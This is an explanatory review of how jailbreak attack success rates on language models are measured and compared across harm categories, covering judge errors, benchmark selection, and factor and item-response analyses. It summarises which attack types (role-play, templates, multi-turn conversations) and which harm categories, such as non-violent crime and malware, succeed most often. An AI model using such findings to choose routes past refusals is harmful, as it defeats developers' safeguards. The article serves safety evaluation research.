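# Attack success across harm categories, and whether safety evaluation needs harmful test prompts

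## How jailbreak tests are scored and what is in dispute

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a fraud, a weapon or a campaign of abuse. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse to give. Researchers test a model's resistance by running many known jailbreaks against it. The percentage that work is the attack success rate, and people routinely use it to argue that one model is safer than another.

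These percentages vary with the subject of the request. A model may comply often when the request concerns fraud and seldom when it concerns weapons. Each model may have many separate weaknesses, one for each kind of harm, in which case testers have to look for every one. Or it may have a single general tendency to comply or refuse, which affects every kind of harm but some more strongly than others. If so, testers could learn something about the other kinds of harm by measuring one, and they might even be able to measure the tendency with prompts that ask for nothing harmful.

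### From a request to a percentage

A test begins with a plain request, say for help with a fraud. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the steps that follow in a notation worth borrowing. Call the plain request P. An attack turns P into a new prompt, and the model's reply to that new prompt is the response R. A judge J then looks at the response alongside the original request and gives a verdict: 1 if the response counts as unsafe, 0 if it does not. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. For n requests,

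ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

where ASR is the attack success rate. If 200 fraud requests go through the attack and the judge marks 80 of the responses as unsafe, the rate is 40%. Sending the same 200 requests with no attack applied gives the baseline unsafe rate, and the gap between the two numbers is what the attack added.

Every jailbreak test has a harm category, which is the kind of harm the request aims at, such as fraud or weapons. It also has an attack type, which is the kind of disguise or pressure applied. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the two vary independently, since the same attack type can be used with requests from any harm category. So a fair comparison between fraud and weapons has to use the same attacks on both. Otherwise a difference between attacks can be mistaken for a difference between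 harms.

Success rates also depend on the number of tries per request, but are often published without it. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The rival got one response per request, while the higher-scoring method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, to a small Llama 2 model. They sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one response each, although it used a different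 judge.

Some testers have moved away from success rates for such comparisons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. But most of the evidence on harm categories still consists of success rates, which depend heavily on the judge.

### How much the judge matters

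*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most scored responses using either keyword searches or a general-purpose language model with no criteria specific to the question. One common keyword rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. In the paper's collection of responses that had failed in recognisable ways, this rule wrongly passed 74% of the garbled ones and 88% of those that merely restated the question.

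Their alternative is a checklist for each question. They assembled 200 harmful questions, including a core set of 180 that every tested model refused when no attack was applied. For each question they listed the facts and steps that a useful answer must contain, an average of 4.3 points, and six safety experts reviewed the lists. A judge model then only has to decide whether the response contains each point. A response's score is the share of points it contains, and an attack's score is the average over all questions.

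Huang and colleagues ran ten attack methods against five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Earlier claims put the success rates of some of these methods above 90%. Under the checklists, the best of the ten reached about 30%, which is the average of 42% on one small Llama model and 17% on another.

The questions and the unit of scoring also changed, so the drop from 90 to 30 cannot all be attributed to false successes that the checklists caught. A response that covers two points out of five scores 0.4 here, but a yes-or-no judge might record it as a full success, and for some subjects two points could be harmful enough to count as one. A cleaner comparison in the same paper keeps the responses fixed and changes only the judge. For one method, SCAV, the checklists gave a score of 28%, while three other judging systems that use language models gave the same responses 53%, 81% and 88%.

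Two human experts who labelled 700 responses agreed with the checklist judge on 97% and 95% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (93%). This is good evidence that the checklist is applied consistently, but agreement rates can't show whether it captures what people mean by a harmful answer.

Other audits also find large judge errors, though they disagree about the direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the harmful responses but flagged too many harmless ones. Three general-purpose language models made about as many false alarms or fewer, but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that the accuracy of four safety judges was close to chance. That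 result describes difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

Written criteria seem to help wherever researchers try them. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people label 236 responses. Safety classifiers and language models given a generic instruction agreed with the human labels 69% to 87% of the time, while language models given criteria written for each prompt agreed 89% to 95% of the time.

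The test requests can be flawed too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests in which some categories had unsafe rates of 80% to 94% before any attack. Many of the adult-content requests were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test, seven borderline and two plainly fine. When a model answers such questions sensibly, it appears to have failed the test, which makes the category seem dangerous.

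### Two claims about harm categories

The claim that fraud prompts succeed more often than weapons prompts is about averages, while the claim that different models are worst on fraud and on weapons is about how models rank. Neither claim implies the other. GuidedBench reports a difference in averages. Across all its attacks and models, the average score was 30% for illegal ways of making money and 4% for terrorism, though the terrorism figure is rough because it is based on only six questions.

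In an invented example, an evaluator runs the same attacks on three models, A, B and C, using fraud prompts and weapons prompts. The example has one set of fraud results and two alternative sets of weapons results.

| Model | Fraud | Weapons, version 1 | Weapons, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row is identical in both versions, so anyone who saw only the averages could not tell them apart. Attacks succeed twice as often for fraud as for weapons.

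In version 1, A is the weakest model on both subjects and C the strongest. Each model's weapons rate is half its fraud rate, so a tester who measured a fourth model at 50% on fraud could reasonably expect about 25% on weapons. A single general tendency to comply or refuse could explain these results, given that weapons requests are harder to get through. In version 2, the models' order on weapons is the reverse of their order on fraud, so model C resists fraud requests best and weapons requests worst. No single tendency can produce that pattern. Something specific to the category must affect the results, perhaps a difference in what each developer trained the model to refuse.

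Real results are messier than either version, and three models are far too few to compare rankings. Two unrelated rankings of three models would be identical one time in six. Small test sets also add noise. With 25 prompts per category, a model whose true rate is 20% will score below 12% or above 28% on about one run in five, so B and C will sometimes swap places by chance.

Li and colleagues found a pattern like the table's in real models. They compared three models with overall unsafe rates of 18.6% to 20.9% on a mix of plain requests and attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three on suicide and self-harm (20.1%, against 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6) and the lowest on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. On radiological and nuclear questions alone, the rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%, but this was the widest gap among 34 subcategories, so some of it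 is probably due to chance.

So category-specific differences exist, but this comparison is poorly suited to showing how much they matter relative to a general tendency to be unsafe. Li and colleagues picked the three models because their overall unsafe rates were nearly the same, which removes almost all the variation that a general tendency could explain. Across all eleven models in the study, unsafe rates ranged from 2% to 33% on the easier of its two prompt sets.

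In GuidedBench, Huang and colleagues split the variation in their checklist scores into a part due to the model (23%), a part due to the topic (14%) and a remainder (63%). This split can't show whether particular models fail on particular topics, as in version 2, because that variation would fall in the remainder with everything else the model and topic averages leave out. The part due to topic also depends on the judge, and shrank to 2% under the rule that looks for refusal phrases.

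Judge errors can distort both claims, in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relevant formula. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% for both fraud and hate, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses in each category. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses about fraud and 25% of those about hate, the measured rates will be 22% and 38%, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors. This could happen in practice, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied between harm categories. However, such errors don't change how the models rank if the judge has the same error rates for every model and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

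Judge errors that vary from model to model are worse for the ranking question. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge leans towards false alarms on the first system and towards misses on the second. They also cite a real example, in which two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful ones, but seldom made this mistake with other models. If a judge misreads one model's style in every category, that model will look weak in all of them, and the result will resemble a general tendency.

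### What "without harmful prompts" can mean

If a general tendency exists, testers might be able to stop using harmful prompts, which ask for something dangerous, illegal or abusive. People use "testing without harmful prompts" to mean at least three different arrangements.

In the most modest of them, testers never give the new model a harmful prompt, but they do give them to other models. They first run the usual attacks on a set of reference models and record the success rates. They then give the new model harmless prompts, called probes, and estimate its rate from the rates of the reference models that answer similarly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) takes this approach. In the table, A, B and C would be the reference models. If a new model answers the probes much as B does, its estimated rate is 40% for fraud and, in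 either version, 20% for weapons. This method still requires harmful prompts and still produces harmful answers from the reference models, but testers don't have to repeat the attacks on each new model. They also avoid some practical trouble. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries often got accounts suspended.

A much stricter arrangement allows no harmful prompts at all, even on reference models, so the tester has no measured success rates on harmful prompts to predict from. One option is to tell the model to withhold some harmless piece of information and see whether attacks can obtain it anyway. This gives a valid success rate for the harmless secret, but nobody can tell from such tests alone whether that rate is related to the rates for fraud or weapons. Establishing that requires either at least one comparison using harmful prompts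 or an argument from what is known about how refusal works inside models.

The phrase can also refer to the output, in which case harmful prompts are allowed as long as the model returns nothing dangerous. A tester might stop the model after its first few words and record whether it had begun to refuse. This avoids accumulating dangerous text, but the tester still needs the full collection of harmful requests and can't see whether the answer would have been useful. Models also sometimes open with agreement and then decline. In GuidedBench, a rule that looked for agreeable phrases such as "Sure" wrongly counted 85% of those responses as successful attacks.

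## How attack success differs between harm categories

Benchmark results differ on which harm categories are most vulnerable to attack, and they differ most on crimes against children. In one large test, child sexual exploitation had the lowest attack success rate of 11 categories, at about 15%. In another, child abuse had one of the highest rates of 26 categories, at 79% or more. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two teams chose their requests and judged the responses, but a few differences between categories appear in most of the tests.

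### Eleven categories with and without an attack

The lower figure comes from the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. Three are small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The team chose 24 requests for each of 11 harm categories. Each system responded to every request in its plain form and then in versions altered by jailbreak attacks. The published results cover 11 attacks, and the team left out a twelfth because the automatic judge could not assess it properly.

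Maple and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe share of responses to plain requests − safe share of responses under attack

For violent crimes, the share of safe responses fell from 98.44% to 83.33%, a drop of 15.11 points, which equals the attack success rate minus the baseline unsafe rate.

| Harm category | Unsafe responses to plain requests (of 192) | Baseline unsafe rate | Attack success rate | Resilience Gap (points) |
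|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
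| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Each category has 192 plain responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the lowest and highest baseline rates correspond to 3 and 39 unsafe responses. All 3 could be answers to a single request, and the 39 could come from just five requests that almost every system answered. The difference between 3 and 39 is unlikely to be chance, but the table isn't enough to show that neighbours such as defamation (22) and intellectual property (27) differ.

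The harm categories differed much less under attack than at baseline, with attack success rates spanning only 8 points and baseline rates almost 19. The rates for violent crimes and weapons, which systems had refused most reliably, rose the most, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly. The order of the categories also changed, and the correlation between the two sets of rates is only about 0.5. Success rates varied more by type of attack than by type of harm. They averaged 12% for the weakest group of attacks and 36% for role-play and template attacks, a span of 24 points.

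The requests are not a random sample of each category, which makes the category rates harder to compare. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those to which at least two systems gave an unsafe response. They then favoured the requests that most systems handled safely, and two reviewers picked the final 24 from the top 75 in each category. Every category therefore has requests that most systems refuse and a few do not. This means there are refusals for an attack to overcome, but it also removes much of the difference between subjects that systems nearly always refuse and subjects they often answer.

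Every request that passed the screening had an unsafe rate of at least 17% there (two of 12), but the average rate on the eight test systems was 11%, and for violent crimes it was under 2%. Many of the unsafe verdicts that let violent requests pass the screening probably came from weaker systems or from judge errors.

The other feature is the bar for calling a response unsafe. The MLCommons standard gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. A 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, except that only practical help counts for privacy and sexual content. In five categories (hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content) the text itself is the harm, so a finished piece of writing can earn a 2 for practical help without containing any instructions. Those five averaged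 16% at baseline and 20% under attack, compared with 7% and 17% for the other six. The scoring rule may explain some of the baseline difference.

### Why the categories moved closer together

Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise a request so that systems no longer recognise it, which would reduce safety most for the subjects that systems refuse most reliably. They also point out that categories with a high baseline rate of unsafe responses have less room to rise. This limit can't explain much here, because even for sexual content, 80% of responses to plain requests were safe and could have become unsafe.

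Judge error is a more serious possibility. Compared with human labels, the team's automatic judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. False alarms raise low attack success rates more than high ones, because a category with few harmful responses has more harmless ones to misjudge.

Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark run. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, a category with no harmful responses would still show an attack success rate of 37.9%, but the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. The rate for child sexual exploitation, including any false alarms, was 14.78%. If the judge made false alarms equally often in every category, it therefore wrongly flagged at most about 15% of harmless responses under attack. The human-checked set came from only 15 requests, and its responses may have been unusually hard to judge.

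Suppose the false-alarm rate under attack was 10% and the judge still missed 16.4% of harmful responses. By the formula for measured rates, the lowest and highest figures, 14.78% and 22.66%, would correspond to true rates of about 6.5% and 17.2%. The top category would then be 2.6 times as vulnerable as the bottom one, compared with 1.5 times in the published rates. The true rate for violent crimes would be about 9%, so nearly half of its measured attack success rate would be due to the judge's errors.

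In percentage points, though, the correction is small. The true rates in this example span 10.7 points, and they would span only 11.5 even at the highest false-alarm rate the data allow, compared with almost 19 for the measured baseline. Uniform errors could produce the whole narrowing only if the judge also missed about half of the harmful responses under attack. So false alarms could easily exaggerate how far the safest categories rose, but they probably account for only a minor part of the narrowing. Errors that differ by category could account for more of it, and Maple and colleagues accept that their judge's errors may vary in this way.

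A third explanation starts from the fact that nearly all of the overall rise comes from the three small models. Their average gap was about 21 points, while the average for all eight models was 7.57, so the five large ones must average roughly zero. The gap for one of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may be too high, because one attack used that model to write its prompts and the team had also used it to choose the most effective attack settings.

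Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps. They gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, which their data can't separate:

- The system may fail to make sense of a heavily altered request and reply with something harmless.
- The judge may fail to decode a harmful response that the system gave in an altered form.
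- The system may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the request is about, in which case it would also refuse a harmless question put the same way.

Refusing prompts because of their form would narrow the gap between categories. Suppose a system refuses three quarters of all attack prompts for this reason. A category with a baseline unsafe rate of 20% falls to 5%, and one with a baseline of 2% falls to 0.5%, so the difference shrinks from 18 points to 4.5. If small systems also fail to recognise disguised requests about violence and weapons, their unsafe rates rise most where the baseline was lowest. An average over both groups of systems would then show high categories falling and low ones rising, much as in the table. Category results for each system would show whether this happened, but MLCommons is withholding them until it can attach margins of error.

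### The opposite result for child abuse

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five small or low-cost models with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims in 26 categories. High-risk medical and financial advice, computer intrusion, phishing and child abuse all had attack success rates of at least 79%. The lowest rates, down to about 60%, were for conversations in which the AI manipulates users or encourages them to rely on it too much.

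These rates are high everywhere because most of the prompts in Song and colleagues' collection had already worked on models similar to the ones in the main test. The team trained language models to write attacking conversations, tried the results on four open models, and kept conversations that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. Another model rewrote borderline cases, which were then tried again. The team then trained the attack-writing models again on the successes and repeated the cycle.

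This selection can hide large differences in difficulty. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts on fraud pass the filter but only 5 of 100 on child abuse. If 80% of the passing attempts in each category then succeed on new models, the models look equally vulnerable to both, although an initial attempt was ten times as likely to work for fraud. The category rates measure how well a successful attack carries over to other models.

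The share of each category that survived the filter may be a better guide to difficulty. Song and colleagues sorted both their original list of harmful aims and their final conversations into nine broad categories:

| Broad category | Share of original aims | Share of final conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk regulated advice | 8.2% | 24.8% |
| Cyber intrusion and malware | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| Privacy, property and public order | 14.5% | 13.2% |
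| Harmful speech and misinformation | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| Weapons and hazardous substances | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Self-harm and manipulation by AI | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Violence and exploitation | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| Sexual and adult content | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Fraud and market deception | 20.2% | 8.7% |

The share for advice tripled, while the share for fraud fell by more than half. Song and colleagues attribute the changes to how hard each category is to jailbreak and how strongly safety training suppresses it. The share for violence and exploitation fell by about a third, which suggests that these subjects were harder than average to attack.

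The category also has a different scope in each benchmark. MLCommons tests only child sexual exploitation, while Song and colleagues include any abuse, endangerment or crime involving children. MLCommons applies a stricter standard to this category than to others, since fictional framing is no excuse and judges may not assume a benign purpose. That should raise the measured rate, so the standard can't explain why the MLCommons figure is so low.

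Conversations may also weaken refusals that hold against a single message. Song and colleagues found that, in the five categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised success rates by as much as 44.8 points. The comparison favours the conversations, though, because a different model wrote the single prompts and they covered only harmful aims for which a six-turn attack had already succeeded.

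Defences changed the order of the categories again. Song and colleagues tried two, and the overall attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62% to 18% with one and 24% with the other. Computer intrusion, one of the five weakest categories without a defence, became one of the strongest, alongside weapons and fraud. Advice, adult content and harmful speech became the weakest.

### Disagreement between judges

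The success rate in MultiBreak depends heavily on which model judges the same responses. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the rate was 83% with Llama Guard (a safety classifier from Meta) as the judge and 27% with GPT-4o-mini. When people labelled a sample of the DeepSeek model's responses, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini only 13% of the time. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the responses that people considered harmless.

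The disagreement between judges varies by category. Song and colleagues compared the GPT judge with a third judge, Qwen3Guard, on the same small model. Agreement was 91% for financial theft and economic crime but only 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice. Agreement here appears to mean the share of one judge's unsafe verdicts that the other judge also reached, and the paper reports it for only these two categories. The contrast makes sense because most people would recognise instructions for stealing money as harmful, whereas a reasonable answer to a legal question may break one policy and comply with another.

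This makes the high rates for advice especially doubtful. The MLCommons standard allows full answers to medical, legal and financial questions if the system adds a disclaimer. Maple and colleagues left the category out because testing a jailbreak that only removes a disclaimer seemed pointless. The category that grew most in MultiBreak is therefore one where the MLCommons standard would accept many of the same answers.

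### Categories taken from criminal law

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from criminal law, whereas most benchmarks take theirs from company policies, which cover some crimes in detail and omit others. It has 630 questions, written by hand, on 76 types of crime from California law and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US state laws. It groups the crimes by victim: a person, property, society or an animal. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored each response from 1 (no useful harmful content) to 5 (highly detailed and specific), so the results are average scores, not success rates.

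Tseng and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them now old, with up to ten attacks. Google's Gemini models were most vulnerable on property crimes under nearly every attack, and usually least vulnerable on crimes against people and animals. Several open models had a different pattern. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B were weak on crimes against both people and property, and somewhat stronger on crimes against society. According to the paper's abstract, models are more vulnerable on harm to society than on harm to individuals, but the detailed results don't consistently support this.

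Strong attacks removed most of the differences between categories, as they did in the MLCommons benchmark. Under the attacks that keep refining a prompt until it works, the Gemini and GPT models scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for all four kinds of victim, except for one score of 4.2. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for categories to differ. This can't explain the narrowing in the MLCommons results, where rates stayed below 23%.

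Some striking results in the finer categories rest on little evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged the maximum score on questions about false imprisonment and human trafficking under three attacks, but that type of crime has only two questions. The result for embezzlement is more convincing, since it has ten questions and ranked among the worst types under five attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that types of crime missing from earlier benchmarks usually scored higher than familiar ones. They take this as evidence of blind spots in safety testing. Developers may have trained their models on the familiar subjects, but the new questions may also sound less dangerous, and nobody has matched the two sets for severity.

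Here too, the judges disagreed on borderline questions. Three judge models with identical instructions gave a response about setting up an anonymous dating profile 1, 3 and 4 out of 5, because one treated it as privacy advice and the others flagged possible deception. The judges agreed much more on the ranking of attacks and of the four broad groups, so comparing property crimes with crimes against people is more reliable than making a claim about any single type of crime.

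### The differences that recur

The most consistent finding is that models resist requests about terrorism, mass-casualty weapons and violent crime better than requests about non-violent crime and computer misuse. This pattern appears in the MLCommons baseline rates and, more weakly, in its attack success rates. It also appears in GuidedBench, where terrorism scored far lower than illegal ways of making money. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated one attack on Llama 2 7B while giving the model different personalities. The model resisted under every personality for 67% of terrorism requests but only 12% of malicious software requests. They sorted the requests using categories that Chu and colleagues (2025) had derived from the policies of five major providers for an earlier benchmark, JailbreakRadar.

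Three separate teams found this with different judges and different sets of models and attacks, so the direction is probably real. The size is much less certain. Park and colleagues had only 12 terrorism requests, against 162 for malicious software, and GuidedBench had even fewer on terrorism. In the MLCommons results, which have equal numbers of requests per category, non-violent crimes were less than 4 points above violent crimes under attack. MultiBreak gives only partial support. Intrusion and phishing were among its weakest categories, but fraud's share fell by more than half in the selection, and computer intrusion was among the strongest categories once defences were in place.

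Hate and sexual content also tend to be among the weaker categories when models are refusing most requests. Both were among the weakest in the MLCommons baseline, and harmful speech and adult content were among the three weakest categories in MultiBreak with defences in place. Companies differ over how much of this material to allow, so a developer might not count some of these responses as failures. The pattern is less stable under attack. In the MLCommons test, sexual content went from the weakest category to the seventh weakest.

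The studies disagree about crimes against children. This category had the lowest rate under attack of the 11 that MLCommons tested. Park and colleagues tried only ten child endangerment requests on Llama 2 7B, and it resisted 60% of them under every personality they used. MultiBreak's figure suggests weaker resistance, but most of the conversations behind it had already succeeded against other models. The evidence for strong resistance is therefore somewhat better, at least against single prompts. It is still unclear whether that resistance lasts through a long conversation, because nobody has tested the same unfiltered requests about children both as single prompts and in long conversations.

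## Whether models weak in one category are weak in the others

To learn whether models that do badly on fraud also do badly on terrorism, researchers need separate results for each model and a way to find shared patterns among thousands of noisy responses. Psychologists faced a similar problem over a century ago, when they asked whether pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. In 2026 two teams applied methods that grew out of that work to harmful requests. One team concluded that refusal is mostly a single trait, while the other concluded that a single trait can't account for the responses.

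### Looking for a shared factor

Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose a tester has unsafe rates for many models in four harm categories. The correlation between two categories is close to 1 if models weak in one are nearly always weak in the other, and close to 0 if a model's rate in one doesn't help predict its rate in the other. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved ways in which models differ, called latent factors, that could produce all of these correlations.

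Researchers often judge how many factors they need by looking at the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between models a single weighted score can capture. The second measures how much another, unrelated score can add, and so on. With four categories, the eigenvalues add up to 4. If every pair of categories has a correlation of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 3.4 and the other three are 0.2 each, so the first is 17 times the second.

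The ratio can also be fairly high when the categories clearly form two groups. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between violence and weapons, 0.9 between fraud and computer misuse, and 0.5 between every other pair. The eigenvalues are then 2.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The first is still 3.2 times the second, because a model that is weak on one group tends to be somewhat weak on the other.

A dominant factor is a general tendency only if it affects all the categories in the same direction. In the second version of the invented results for models A, B and C, the models' order on weapons was the reverse of their order on fraud, a correlation of −1. A single factor explains those results perfectly, but it is a trade-off between the two categories.

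### Separating a hard prompt from a weak model

A model can have a high unsafe rate because it is weak or because its test prompts were hard. Item response theory, a method behind many standardised exams, separates the two by estimating values for every model and every prompt. In its most common form, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's strength, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a higher b means even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely, and a higher a means the prompt separates safer from less safe models more sharply. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

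Take two invented models, X with a strength of 1 and Y with a strength of −1, and four prompts:

| Prompt | a | b | Model X responds safely | Model Y responds safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 88% | 50% |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| High discrimination | 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Low discrimination | 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 43% |

If a tester gave X only prompts like the hard one and Y only prompts like the easy one, both would respond safely half the time and look equally safe. But if other models have answered both kinds of prompt, their responses show which kind is harder, and the method can rate X as safer than Y. Software estimates all the values together by searching for the ones that make the observed responses most probable.

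These values are only relative. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average model's strength to 0. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. Every 2026 model may refuse a prompt that some 2024 models refused and others complied with.

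The formula gives each model one θ for all harm categories, so a category can affect the results only through its prompts. If fraud prompts are harder than weapons prompts, every model will have a higher unsafe rate on fraud. But as long as a is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to respond safely to each prompt, so X can't be safer than Y on fraud and less safe on weapons. If real models often change order between categories, an accurate description needs more than one θ per model.

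Getting a sensible θ from a benchmark doesn't show that a single θ is enough. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks separately, and ranking models by θ gave almost the same order as ranking them by ordinary score (a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on each). But a single θ would follow the overall score closely even if the benchmark mixed unrelated skills. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be one trait, since a model can refuse direct requests well and still do badly against other kinds of attack.

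### A dominant factor in ten languages

The evidence for a single trait comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It tested 61 configurations of commercial models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in 18 categories, each in ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million responses in all. GPT-5.2 judged a response safe if it clearly refused, or if it declined the harmful part and gave only general information.

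Zhang and colleagues report unsafe rates from 2.3% to 28.1% and high correlations between the harm categories. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required before treating safety as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

The result was weaker on XSafety, a second set of prompts with 14 categories. The ratio was 3.31, and the team calls the case for a single dimension borderline. Noise may be part of the reason, because they collected only one response per prompt. In their simulation with exactly one true factor, the main component captured 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten, so random differences between responses could have hidden a strong factor. But the XSafety categories may also be more separate, since the invented example with two groups had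 almost the same ratio. Recalculating the MultiJail ratio from one response per prompt would help show which explanation is right.

The 61 configurations also vary much less than 61 separate models would, because they come from 16 base models, each tested with up to four sampling settings, which control how random the responses are. These settings barely affected safety. Two configurations of the same model differed in θ by 0.044 on average. Configurations of different models differed by 0.465 on average, even when their overall unsafe rates were within one percentage point of each other.

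Near-copies make the result look more certain than it is, though they don't by themselves make categories look more correlated. Zhang and colleagues repeated their item response analysis with one configuration per base model and got almost the same ranking of models. They didn't report an eigenvalue ratio for those 16 configurations, so the strongest evidence for a single factor still comes from the larger set.

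With so few base models, one family can strongly affect the correlation between categories. Four of the 16 were Grok models, whose unsafe rates ran from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. In a hypothetical set of 16 models, 12 have unrelated unsafe rates in two categories, with a standard deviation of 4 points in each. The other four vary in the same way, but their rates are 20 points higher in both categories. The correlation across all 16 would be about 0.82, although it would be zero within either group. It would reflect a real shared factor, because the four permissive models are worse in both categories, but it wouldn't help a tester predict one category from the other among the remaining 12.

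Zhang and colleagues' own results show signs of differences between categories. Most configurations handled requests for personal information more safely than any other category. The ranking of bullying and harassment varied much more, with the middle half of its rankings spanning ten places out of 18. The team reports a Kendall's W of 0.465, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (full agreement). This appears to measure how similarly the configurations ranked the categories. If strength and difficulty alone decided the results, and every prompt had the same discrimination, W would be close to 1. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because unsafe rates are so low that a few responses can move a category several places.

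The team also tested how well their method predicted held-out responses. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The full method reached 0.94, but a simple average for each prompt in each language, which ignores the model, reached 0.89. An average for each model, which ignores the prompt, reached only 0.70. So the prompt mattered much more than the model in determining whether a response was safe, and a general tendency can account for most of the differences between models without having much influence on any single response.

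When a whole model family was held back, the simple prompt averages did slightly better than the full method (0.86 against 0.83). This test is harder because the method has no responses from which to estimate the new family's strength.

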